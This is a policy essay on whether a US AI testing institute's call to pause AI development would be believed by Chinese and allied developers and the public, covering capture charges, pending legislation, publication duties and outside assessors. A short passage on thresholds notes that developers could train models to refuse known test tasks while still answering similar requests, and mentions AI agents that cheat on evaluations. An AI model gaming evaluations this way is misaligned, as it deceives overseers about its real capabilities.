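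The NSA could have avoided all this in 1997 by writing down the procedure and the starting times. Solinas himself seems to have misremembered what he did. An institute that sets a danger threshold for AI models without explaining it makes the same mistake. Even if it chose the threshold honestly, it will have trouble proving that later, when the staff have left and the notes are gone.

Foreigners were probably right to suspect Dual_EC_DRBG and wrong to suspect the curves, but the two cases looked similar from outside because in both a spy agency gave a standards agency unexplained numbers. A Chinese developer hearing a pause call would also struggle to tell whether suspicion was justified, and would have to decide without waiting 26 years for an answer.

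### What Washington and Beijing have shown of their intentions

On November 20, 2026, the US House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They announced the results under the title *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*. In the foreword, the committees' Republican chairmen compare the models to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid billions to remove.

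The chairmen treat the free release of Chinese models as a state strategy to make other countries dependent. They cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and report that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models. Their first group of recommendations is titled "Build the American Alternative".

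The chairmen also draw on the institute's work, citing NIST's finding that the newest model from Z.ai (which they call by its older name, Zhipu) was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The finding is probably right, but Z.ai's managers would see the chairmen using an official measurement of danger to argue for replacing their product with an American one. The Commerce Department also has Z.ai on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it. If the institute asked Z.ai to pause, the company's managers could easily see the request as another trade measure.

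The same document contains reasons to think an American warning could be sincere. It expresses concern that anyone can strip the safeguards from the Z.ai model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. It also describes hacks of several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. People who fear such attacks have an honest reason to want Chinese developers to slow down, as well as a commercial one.

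Relations between Trump and Xi have been warmer than those between Congress and Beijing. The two presidents met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and were expected to meet again in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). After the Washington meeting, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). American officials could use it to send Beijing evidence of a danger before announcing a pause, though it is far from an agreement to stop anything.

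In September, Xi urged AI safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that they repeated those positions in Shenzhen, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, emphasizes "strategic stability" and a plan to work out the steps toward it.

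The American account includes a more specific commitment. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC after returning from Shenzhen that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on basic guardrails, but added that the United States had further restricted advanced chip sales to China just before the meeting.

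Beijing officially supports restraint more than Washington does. China gives up little by taking this position, because rules that slow all frontier developers would mostly slow American companies. Still, Xi's statements would make it awkward for Chinese officials to dismiss a well-documented American warning without considering it.

A pause call from the institute would contradict what President Trump told Xi in November, which should make it more convincing, since the administration would be abandoning a policy it had publicly defended. But Chinese officials have watched Washington restrict chips for years in the name of security, and many would suspect that a pause was the next restriction. The institute would struggle to overcome that suspicion with a test result alone.

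Recent events also give foreigners little reason to expect a pause to follow fixed rules. The Commerce Department imposed and lifted the June order against Anthropic by private letter within three weeks. The trade truce between the United States and China runs only until January 10, 2027, although both sides have said they will maintain it. If a pause had no published end condition, a Chinese developer would have to assume that Washington could drop it at the next summit or after the next election.

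### Developers in allied countries

Allies might not take the institute's word. When ISO first consulted its members about Simon and Speck, Russia supported the American proposal, while Germany and Norway, both NATO members, objected. The June order later barred users in allied countries from two American models on the same terms as everyone else.

Allied developers can nevertheless find out more easily than Chinese ones whether a danger is real. Britain and Japan have their own AI institutes. If the British institute confirmed a finding, a developer in London or Paris would not need to rely on the American one. South Korean companies would also find a warning about hacking easier to believe after the attacks on their country's banks.

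Companies in allied countries have less to fear from the American military, but they compete with American companies for customers. A French developer such as Mistral might suspect that American companies would keep selling their existing models during the pause and use their larger sales forces to take its customers. It might also suspect that the American government would let American companies restart first.

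How much complying with a pause would hurt allied developers depends on how the institute defines the pause. If it covered only training runs above a very large size, most of them could carry on because they work below that size, and some would benefit from the chance to catch up. A broader pause on releases would hurt them more than their American rivals, because smaller companies have less money to survive without new products.

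Washington also has more power over allied developers than over Chinese ones. Many allied developers rent computers from American cloud companies and buy American chips without special permission, and the Commerce Department could threaten to change that. They might therefore comply without believing the call. Their compliance would look like trust while the threat lasted, but the threat would give European governments another reason to reduce their dependence on American technology.

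### If American companies visibly stopped

There is a good argument that this distrust doesn't matter much, because foreign developers don't have to trust the institute if they can see American companies losing money on the pause. A company that was only pretending to pause would avoid shutting down a profitable product and leaving its data centers idle.

Whether a liar would in fact avoid it depends on the amounts. Let C be what the American side visibly loses by stopping, G what it gains when foreign developers stop too, and H the harm it expects the pause to prevent. An honest government will accept the loss if C is smaller than G + H. A dishonest one, which knows there is no danger, will accept it if C is smaller than G. Stopping therefore proves sincerity only when:

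G < C < G + H

Suppose the American side gains $5 billion if foreign developers stop. If a pause costs American companies $2 billion in sales, a dishonest government would still call one, so the sacrifice doesn't prove that the call is honest. If it costs them $10 billion, only a government that expected the pause to prevent more than $5 billion in harm would call one.

G could be large even if American companies really stop. A pause that everyone obeys preserves the current ranking, which benefits whoever is ahead. The House chairmen warn against assuming that Chinese models still trail by a safe six months in areas such as hacking. A leader who thinks rivals are catching up has more reason to want a pause, so Chinese developers could believe that American companies had stopped and still doubt that the danger was the reason.

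Foreigners would also have to be able to see the sacrifice, and at present they could see only part of it:

| What American companies would have to stop | What outsiders can see today |
|---|---|
| Selling the dangerous models | Nearly everything, since any customer can check |
| Training larger models | Very little, since the same chips can train a new model or serve customers of an old one |
| Using unreleased models for their own research | Almost nothing |
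| Work for the military and intelligence agencies | Almost nothing, because much of it is classified |

Government work may be the hardest part of a pause for foreign developers to believe. Officials who thought a model too dangerous for the public might still want it for the NSA, and a pause that exempted national security would let the most advanced work continue where foreigners can't inspect it. The commitment Bessent described would not help, because it concerns who makes military decisions, not whether anyone stops building the systems.

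The losses would also have to fall on all the leading American companies. The June order against Anthropic would have been more persuasive abroad if it had also hit companies on good terms with the White House.

The argument from visible costs is therefore right in principle, but nobody can yet carry out the kind of pause it describes. Visible costs may be enough to make a call believable if it covers only the sale of a finished model, as in the nerve agent case, because foreign developers can check for themselves that the model is no longer on sale. If the call were for a halt to training, they would again have to trust Washington.

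### Belief without compliance

Suppose the evidence is so good that a Chinese developer accepts it completely. It might still keep training, because its own decision doesn't determine whether someone else builds the dangerous model. The following numbers are illustrative and show how good each outcome is for the Chinese developer:

| | American companies stop | American companies continue |
|---|---|---|
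| **It stops** | 8 | 0 |
| **It continues** | 6 | 3 |

The developer most wants everyone to stop. Its worst outcome is to stop alone, since it then loses ground and faces the danger anyway. If p is its estimate of the chance that the American companies will stop, it should stop when:

8p > 6p + 3(1 − p), which gives p > 60%

Now suppose the institute convinces it that the danger is worse than it thought, by an amount h, whenever anyone continues. Subtracting h from every outcome except the one in which everyone stops changes the condition to:

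p > 3 ÷ (5 + h)

With h = 2, the developer needs to be only 43% sure that the American companies will comply, instead of 60%. Better evidence of danger therefore lowers the required confidence, and very strong evidence lowers it a lot, but never to zero, so a developer that was certain the Americans would cheat would continue no matter how frightened it was.

In practice the problem is harder because there are more than two parties. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai compete with one another as well as with American companies. If a developer needed six rivals to stop and thought each had an independent 90% chance of stopping, the chance of all six stopping would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%, which is below the original 60% threshold. Waiting a few weeks to see who stops first also has little downside when the dangerous model is still months away, and every company can reason this way.

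Beijing could solve part of this problem by ordering all Chinese developers to stop at once. The institute would then have to convince the Chinese government, whose intelligence services can look for signs of American cheating. The government also has a military that wants advanced AI, and it would have to decide whether to stop its own secret work.

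## Whether the public would believe a call, or the absence of one

Unlike the Chinese government, ordinary voters and customers have no intelligence services to check on American companies, so they have to judge the institute mostly by what it announces. They may suspect it of either of two opposite faults.

People may distrust the institute for two reasons. Some may suspect that it will find a danger and stay silent to protect the industry. Its silence will do little to reassure them, but they should take a pause call seriously because it is the opposite of what they expected. Others may suspect regulatory capture, in which companies steer a regulator so that its rules serve them. They may not mind the institute's silence, but they will discount its calls because they think a pause would protect the leading AI companies by holding back smaller competitors.

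Some people hold both suspicions because they think the largest companies get their way whatever happens. They would see either a warning or the lack of one as a favor to those companies, so no announcement could win them over. They would need to know how the institute had reached its decision.

### What people have told pollsters

No pollster appears to have asked the public about the institute. The closest surveys cover the pace of AI or trust in whole governments.

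The Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago (AP-NORC) polled 2,140 US adults on September 24–28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was too fast.

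People can want slower AI for reasons the institute doesn't test for, such as fear of losing their jobs, which a pause over nerve agents wouldn't address. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main concern was that AI would take jobs, including his own.

The poll also asked what the government should prioritize. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it about competing with China. The institute's safety work therefore serves a more popular goal than its competitiveness mandate.

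The institute's closeness to the White House may make the public trust it less, because 67% of respondents disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI. A change of the party in power might not help much. When asked which party would do a better job on AI, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% said neither could be trusted.

Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) comes closer to the question of trust. Pew asked adults in 25 countries whether they trusted each of the three to regulate the use of AI effectively, and counted "some" or "a lot" of trust as a yes. The medians below are the figures for the middle country:

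| Regulator | 25-country median: trust / don't trust | Americans: trust / don't trust |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% / 34% | 43% / 40% |
| United States | 37% / 48% | 44% / 47% |
| China | 27% / 60% | 13% / 76% |

In a Pew survey published in October 2025, Americans trusted the EU to regulate AI about as much as they trusted their own country. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 54% trusted the United States to do so, compared with 36% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. The survey came before the order against Anthropic's models and the reported halt in the institute's publishing, so opinion may have changed.

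At least six in ten adults in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States on AI. People in 14 other countries, including most of the European countries surveyed, generally didn't. This matters because a government that told its companies to obey an American call for a pause would have to defend the decision to its voters.

The answers probably reflect people's general view of the United States more than American AI policy. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favorable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavorable view. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted it, and 15% of those on the left.

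People with low trust in the government wouldn't necessarily disbelieve a pause call. Someone may doubt that the United States will regulate AI "effectively" because they think it is too soft on companies, or because they think it is incompetent or corrupt. The first group would find a pause call surprising and credible, while the second would not find it credible. Pew's question doesn't distinguish between these groups.

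In all 50 states, worry that AI regulation will be too weak is more common than worry that it will be too strict, according to dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*, which summarizes Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. Many of the Democrats who distrust American regulation may therefore be ready to believe a pause call, even from an administration they dislike. They would be much harder to convince that a model was safe because the institute had issued no warning about it.

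### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

The dispute over who would benefit from a slowdown sharpened in the autumn of 2026. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and on November 30 he outlined a law to make it do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI systems that help build their successors, and a way to slow progress at the frontier.

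Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The most far-reaching part of the proposal would let the government block training runs as well as releases. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes this as close to a license to train, because an agency could stop a model it judged too capable for its safeguards even if no harm was imminent. Such an order would be a legally binding call for one developer to pause. Amodei also wants a defined procedure to prevent officials from making these decisions arbitrarily or in secret.

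Other companies made related appeals on the same day. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, though Parekh points out that they named no government role or means of enforcement. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact on human control of AI.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as writing that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". Suppose that audits and resident evaluators cost a company $20 million a year. That would be 0.1% of sales for a company with $20 billion in sales, but 40% for one with $50 million. The large company might welcome the rules even if they made nobody safer.

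How far this objection applies depends on which companies the law covers. In October, Sacks criticized a bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier model. He wrote that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies" but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A higher cutoff would answer much of that criticism, but it could also exempt dangerous small models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards, as VandeHei and Allen note.

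Some people who want stricter regulation are also wary of the companies' role in it. Dave Karpf, who has long analyzed tech executives' manifestos, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued that Amodei should have less power over the outcome, even if his concern is genuine. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump foolish for seeing no need for regulation but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules.

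Parts of the November plan are hard to explain as capture. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that cared only about securing its position would be more likely to ask for one national rule and a shield from liability. Amodei also prefers to base limits on a model's abilities rather than on computing power, and limits based on abilities would restrain the leading companies first.

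Anthropic has made some sacrifices too. It pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. That is some evidence of sincerity, but six weeks is short, and outsiders can't tell what else the company did with the time.

The charge of regulatory capture is therefore plausible for particular provisions but weak as an explanation of the whole plan. It also doesn't establish whether the danger is real, because a rule can benefit Anthropic and still be necessary.

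If the institute called a pause, the public could judge any charge of favoritism partly by who lost money. A halt to the largest training runs would help American startups and allied developers catch up, while a halt to all new releases would favor companies that already have models to sell. A ban on new open-weight models would also remove free competitors to those companies' paid services. The release halt and the open-weight ban could still be justified, but the public would have good reason to ask for stronger evidence.

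### The fear that officials will soften findings

Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, expressed the opposite suspicion to the Associated Press: "we're just going to allow these companies to do whatever they want". Critics of the institute's ties to the White House share her worry.

Sacks's position gives them another reason for concern. In September he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Trump has since commissioned a report on AI's risks from his science and technology council, which Sacks co-chairs. The council's other members may disagree with him, and its report may be frank. But if the report is reassuring, people who already suspect the government of protecting the industry will find it easy to attribute that to Sacks's influence.

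Sacks accepts some forms of restraint. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to and to stop asking for anything in return, and he argued that product liability, rather than a system of approvals, should discipline AI companies, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Relying on liability would avoid the danger of large companies capturing a regulator. But courts usually award damages after someone has been hurt, so liability prevents harm only if companies expect lawsuits and fear them enough to be careful. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and thinks neither is enough alone.

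### What OpenAI's support is worth

OpenAI has asked for a stronger institute, although the institute tests OpenAI's models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* that Altman urged Congress in early June to fund testing by the Commerce Department but to reject a requirement that the government approve models before release.

A skeptic could easily see self-interest in OpenAI's June position, which would have given the institute more resources but no veto. A company that expects to pass a test gains from having a respected office run it, because the company can then tell customers that the government has checked its product. If the office can't stop a release, failing does the company little harm, especially if the results stay private.

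More money could still make the government institute harder on OpenAI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which the government institute would have to evaluate models before release but couldn't block them. If it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Under that rule, a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would prefer an institute with too few staff to finish on time, so OpenAI's request for funding is weak evidence that it wants real testing.

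The company went further in September, when it asked Congress for mandatory national rules that included independent assessment, incident reporting and pre-release evaluations of models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). It also backed a measure requiring outside reviews of companies' models (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Supporting rules that could delay its own products is a more convincing sign of good faith than supporting a budget increase. But Sacks's objection applies here too, since OpenAI can afford to meet requirements that a startup can't.

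No survey measures how a tested company's support affects trust in the tester. Such support probably does little good at present. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by late October lawmakers saw AI leaders as a "monumental political liability". OpenAI's praise will look suspicious to people who see the institute as the industry's friend, and even more so to people who fear industry capture.

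OpenAI's praise for the institute matters less than what it asks the institute to do. If OpenAI asked the institute to publish its results, including the bad ones, OpenAI would be risking its own sales. Funding from Congress also leaves the institute freer than money or computing power from a company, because the company could withdraw its support after an unwelcome finding.

### Why the public mostly sees silence

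If the institute publishes nothing about a new model, the public mostly sees a product launch with no official warning. A rival developer knows more. Its engineers can test the model on the day it goes on sale, and it knows what its own unreleased models of similar size can do. It also gets the institute's findings about its own products.

The rest of what people hear usually comes from the companies selling the AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) finds that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by evaluators the companies chose. A company's report may be accurate, but readers can't learn from it what a government tester thought.

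In the autumn of 2026, journalists and AI companies told the public about possible danger. Axios reported just before Thanksgiving that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei then confirmed Anthropic's delays, and OpenAI disclosed that in September it had paused training its most capable models.

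By then the institute had reportedly stopped publishing, so outsiders couldn't tell how much it knew about those models. It may never have tested them, since its agreements with companies focus on tests before release and these models might never be released. It may have tested them and found nothing alarming, or found a serious danger and warned the companies privately. How voters should respond would depend on which of these happened. If the institute never tested the models, voters might want it to have access to internal models, but if it gave a private warning, the present arrangement might be working.

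A list of tested models would separate some of these cases, but people would also need to know what the institute had tested for. If it had checked a model only for hacking, its silence would be no reassurance about nerve agents. People would also need to know whether the testers had the final version and finished before it went on sale. A company can also change a model's safeguards after a test, which may make the model easier to misuse.

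The institute's past results would be just as useful. Suppose it announced that it had tested 20 American models, found serious problems in four, and confirmed repairs to all four before release. Its silence about the next model it tested would then be some evidence that the model was safe, because people would know that its tests could find problems and that companies acted on them. If it had found no problems in any of the 20, the models might all be safe or the tests might be too easy, and an outside expert would need to examine the methods to find out which.

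People who fear softened findings would also want to know whether anyone had overruled the testers. The institute could report how many warnings its staff had recommended and how many it had issued, without naming the models or describing the dangers. If the numbers differed, journalists and members of Congress would know there was a decision to ask about, which they can't learn from silence alone. The difference wouldn't prove that officials had protected a company, since a manager can have good reasons to reject a weak finding.

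## Changes that could make a call credible

The commerce secretary could allow the institute to report how often officials overruled its testers, but most stronger changes would need an act of Congress. No single change would address every way a pause call can fail. The institute may make too few calls or make them against some companies and spare others, officials may suppress the finding, or nobody may believe the call.

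### Moving the competition and trade tasks

Removing the competitiveness mandate is meant to reduce under-calling and selective calling, since staff would no longer have written orders that give them a reason to go easy on American models. The last of the six tasks on NIST's list would have to move entirely, because it covers both arguing against foreign regulation and securing American dominance of standards. The part of the third task about the adoption of foreign models and the state of international competition would also have to move. The institute should keep testing foreign models, because it can't hold every developer to one standard if it examines only American ones.

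The Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, which promotes American exports, is an obvious place to move the institute's competitiveness tasks. But the commerce secretary would still supervise both the testers and the trade officials, and could settle a dispute between them in private. Moving the tasks to the US Trade Representative's office, which is outside the department, would separate them further from the testing, although the president would still be in charge of both.

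The main risk is that little would change in practice. The FAA still had reasons to protect Boeing after Congress demoted its promotional duty, and officials would still want OpenAI and Anthropic to win. The trade office would probably also ask the institute for its comparisons of American and Chinese models, so the institute's testers would still be contributing to the competition with China. The move is still worthwhile because it has few downsides and removes the sentence that a foreign critic would quote first.

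### What H.R. 9363 would put into law

The institute has no statute of its own, which is why Lutnick could rewrite its tasks in 2025 without a vote. A law could fix its duties and protect its director from dismissal. That would mainly address the suppression of pause calls, but it would also help when directors avoid making warranted calls because they fear for their jobs.

The main attempt is H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on June 18, 2026, with sponsors from both parties. Its stated purpose is "to ensure continued United States leadership" in developing and evaluating AI. A similar bill cleared the same House committee in September 2024 but didn't become law. According to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*, that bill's purpose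 had the same phrase about leadership but specified evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The 2026 version leaves out those three terms.

The House Science Committee rewrote the bill before voting on it. Its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would give the institute its fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The institute would measure risks to national and economic security, test American and "foreign adversary" models, support voluntary standards and compare the two sides' progress. It would also support activities to keep the United States in the lead. The bill would therefore write a competitiveness mandate into law, although a milder one than the one the institute has now, with nothing about fighting foreign regulation or dominating international standards.

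H.R. 9363 would help address one reason the institute might fail to call a pause when one is needed. The institute's present instructions favor "demonstrable risks", which makes it hard to call a halt to training a model that doesn't exist yet. The bill would require the commerce secretary to report to Congress each year on dangerous abilities that AI systems might plausibly gain in the coming years. The committee also adopted an amendment telling the institute to assess trends in AI that does AI research on its own.

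The bill gives the director little protection. The commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would choose the director, and the bill sets no fixed term and no limits on dismissal. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that the hope was for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts", according to ABC News, but the bill requires only that the director be experienced and qualified.

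The bill would give the director a seat in White House discussions of AI policy and the right to send assessments straight to the National Security Council and the White House science office, so a commerce secretary couldn't withhold a finding from them. But under the plan that Reuters relayed in October, the institute's senior officials would already report to the head of that science office and to the national cyber director. The bill would guarantee the institute access to the people who reportedly direct it now, but it wouldn't guarantee that the public learned what the institute found.

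Congress could go further by giving the director a six-year term and allowing dismissal only for misconduct. The courts might not accept that, because in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) the Supreme Court struck down such protection for the single director of a consumer finance regulator. They may rule differently for the institute's director, who would have no enforcement powers and would be appointed by a department head. A weaker option is to make the secretary explain a dismissal to Congress in advance. A law already requires the president to do this 30 days before removing an inspector general, a federal agency's internal watchdog. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without that notice. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

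The bill's secrecy rules would affect a pause call more than its provisions for the director would. Information a company shares with the institute for its work would stay confidential unless the company agreed to publication, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. Those terms would make companies more willing to hand over their models. But in the nerve agent case, the developer could argue that the test results came from a model it had supplied, so nobody could publish them or base an order on them. The argument might not succeed, because the clause covers information that companies provide and may not cover scores the institute calculates itself.

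Chinese open-weight models don't pose this problem, because testers can download them without anyone's permission. H.R. 9363 would also limit voluntary testing agreements to companies outside "foreign adversary" countries. OpenAI could get a private warning and time to fix a flaw, while Z.ai would learn of its flaws from a published report. The institute already treats the companies differently in this way, and the bill would write part of that difference into law.

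Under H.R. 9363, the institute would have no power to regulate or enforce. A separate House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for the institute, twice its present budget, and would expire after five years. Obernolte called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap of 15 on specially paid technical experts.

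The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 on June 25, 2026. The committee's record shows no later action, and an undated page by the advocacy site Modern Action lists no scheduled vote. If the bill doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Obernolte has also drafted a broader AI bill with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would include the institute. That draft would override many state AI laws, which will make it harder to pass.

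### Thresholds published in advance

The most direct remedy for selective pause calls is for the institute to publish its threshold before testing a model, which would make it harder for officials to spare a favored company or punish a disfavored one. H.R. 9363 would take a partial step by requiring the institute to publish, within 180 days, a definition of the AI systems that matter for national or economic security. The definition would determine which models the law covers, but not which test results should trigger a pause.

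A threshold also has to settle how to treat uncertainty. Suppose the rule is that the institute calls a pause if more than half of untrained volunteers complete a harmless imitation of the work with a model's help. It recruits 40 volunteers and 24 succeed, or 60%. With so few people, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be below half. An official who liked the company could call the result inconclusive, and one who disliked it could announce that the model had crossed the line. The rule could remove that choice by requiring the whole margin to be above half. If p is the share who succeed and n the number of volunteers, the institute would call a pause when:

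p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) > 0.5

With 40 volunteers, it takes 26 successes to trigger a call. This rule requires strong evidence, so it would miss some dangerous models, though a larger trial would miss fewer.

Good tests of AI models' chemical risks are starting to appear. In October, Scale AI, which is known for supplying training data to AI developers, released a test called DualChem with the institute to help agencies judge these risks (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). But someone still has to decide how high a score is too high, and a company that does business with developers would be a poor choice for that job.

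Thresholds go out of date quickly. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), cited tests showing that the length of the hacking tasks AI models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that pace, the tasks become about five times longer in a year (2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3). A threshold that no model can reach in January might cover every leading model by December, and companies would then press the institute to raise it. Congress could let the institute change a threshold only after public notice, and never for a model already under test.

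Companies could also game a published threshold. A developer that knew the trial's tasks could train its model to refuse those tasks but still answer similar requests. The institute is aware of the general problem, and its research blog has a post on AI agents that cheat on evaluations. The institute could publish the method and the passing score but keep the tasks secret. Outsiders would then have to trust that the tasks were fair, unless an independent reviewer had checked them.

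### A duty to publish

By August, members of Congress were asking why the institute had stopped publishing its reports. A duty to publish would have required officials to explain this when they stopped. The institute would post a summary of each test within, say, 60 days, unless the commerce secretary signed a refusal. The refusal would also be public and would give the model's name, the legal ground and a date for reconsidering it. This would address suppression directly and make the institute's silence more informative, since the public could see which models had passed.

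H.R. 9363 lets the director publish an evaluation as he or she thinks appropriate but does not require it. That is better than leaving the choice to the White House, but a director whom the secretary can dismiss at any time will rarely use that freedom.

The duty should also cover companies that refuse to be tested. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from Britain's AI Security Institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* adds that the company declined to submit it before release. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but the public learned of the refusal from a newspaper and might otherwise have assumed that the institute had tested the model and found nothing wrong.

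Officials could defeat a duty to publish by signing a refusal every time and citing national security. They could also avoid the deadline by keeping a test open indefinitely, unless Congress counted from the day the institute received the model. Attackers could infer from a refusal that a model probably has a serious flaw, so some notices would have to wait until the company had fixed it. The hardest problem is that American developers submit their models voluntarily, so a company that expects a bad report can withhold its model. A duty to publish therefore works best alongside a legal right to test, which the institute doesn't have.

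### Federally funded research centers as assessors

Someone outside the government could check its judgments. Mingyan Liu's proposal *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, October 2026) criticizes the process that Trump's June order set up, in which the NSA both helps set the classified hacking standard and decides which models meet it. Liu argues that this leaves nobody with the expertise to catch the agency's mistakes.

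Liu suggests that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as assessors. Universities and nonprofit companies run these centers for the government under long-term agreements. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings and staff who know AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud computing services for federal use.

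Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models. The order has no public criteria, so outsiders can't tell why one company was chosen over another.

The proposal would make selective calls among American companies harder. If the NSA placed one company's model over the line and a rival's similar model below it, an assessor with no stake in either would have a record of the discrepancy. The proposal would do less to prevent suppression, because the agencies would keep the final decision and could keep the assessor's disagreement classified. It would not help with the nerve agent case unless Congress or the president extended it, since the June process covers only hacking.

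These centers would not look neutral abroad because they are independent of AI companies but not of the US government, which pays for them. Liu counts their working relationships with the agencies that run the June process as an advantage, and they do help with speed and security. But a Chinese developer would see the Pentagon choosing the NSA's contractors to check the NSA. Germans and Israelis who refused to trust the NSA's ciphers might see it much the same way. The centers could win over some allied experts by publishing their methods and adding foreign scientists to their teams, as NIST's advisers did when they recruited a Belgian cryptographer to examine its standards in 2014, though classification would limit how much those scientists could see.

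### A second finding from Britain or the European Union

A foreign developer would be more likely to believe a call to pause if a body with a different industrial stake reached the same conclusion. Britain's AISI is the best-known candidate. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said it was founded to help provide "publicly accountable evaluations of AI systems". The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, describes its current mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The mission does not mention promoting British companies.

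The ministers who oversee AISI do want growth. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (February 2025) announced both the institute's present name and an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy. Narayan told Parliament in September 2026 that Britain should be a country that "develops, deploys, and benefits from the most advanced AI". The address on the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) shows that he holds posts in both the Cabinet Office, which houses AISI, and the business department. In that letter, the chair of a parliamentary committee complained that the head of a British research funding agency had kept his post while taking a lobbying job at Anthropic. The agency doesn't test AI models, but a skeptic could cite the case as evidence of how close Anthropic is to the British state.

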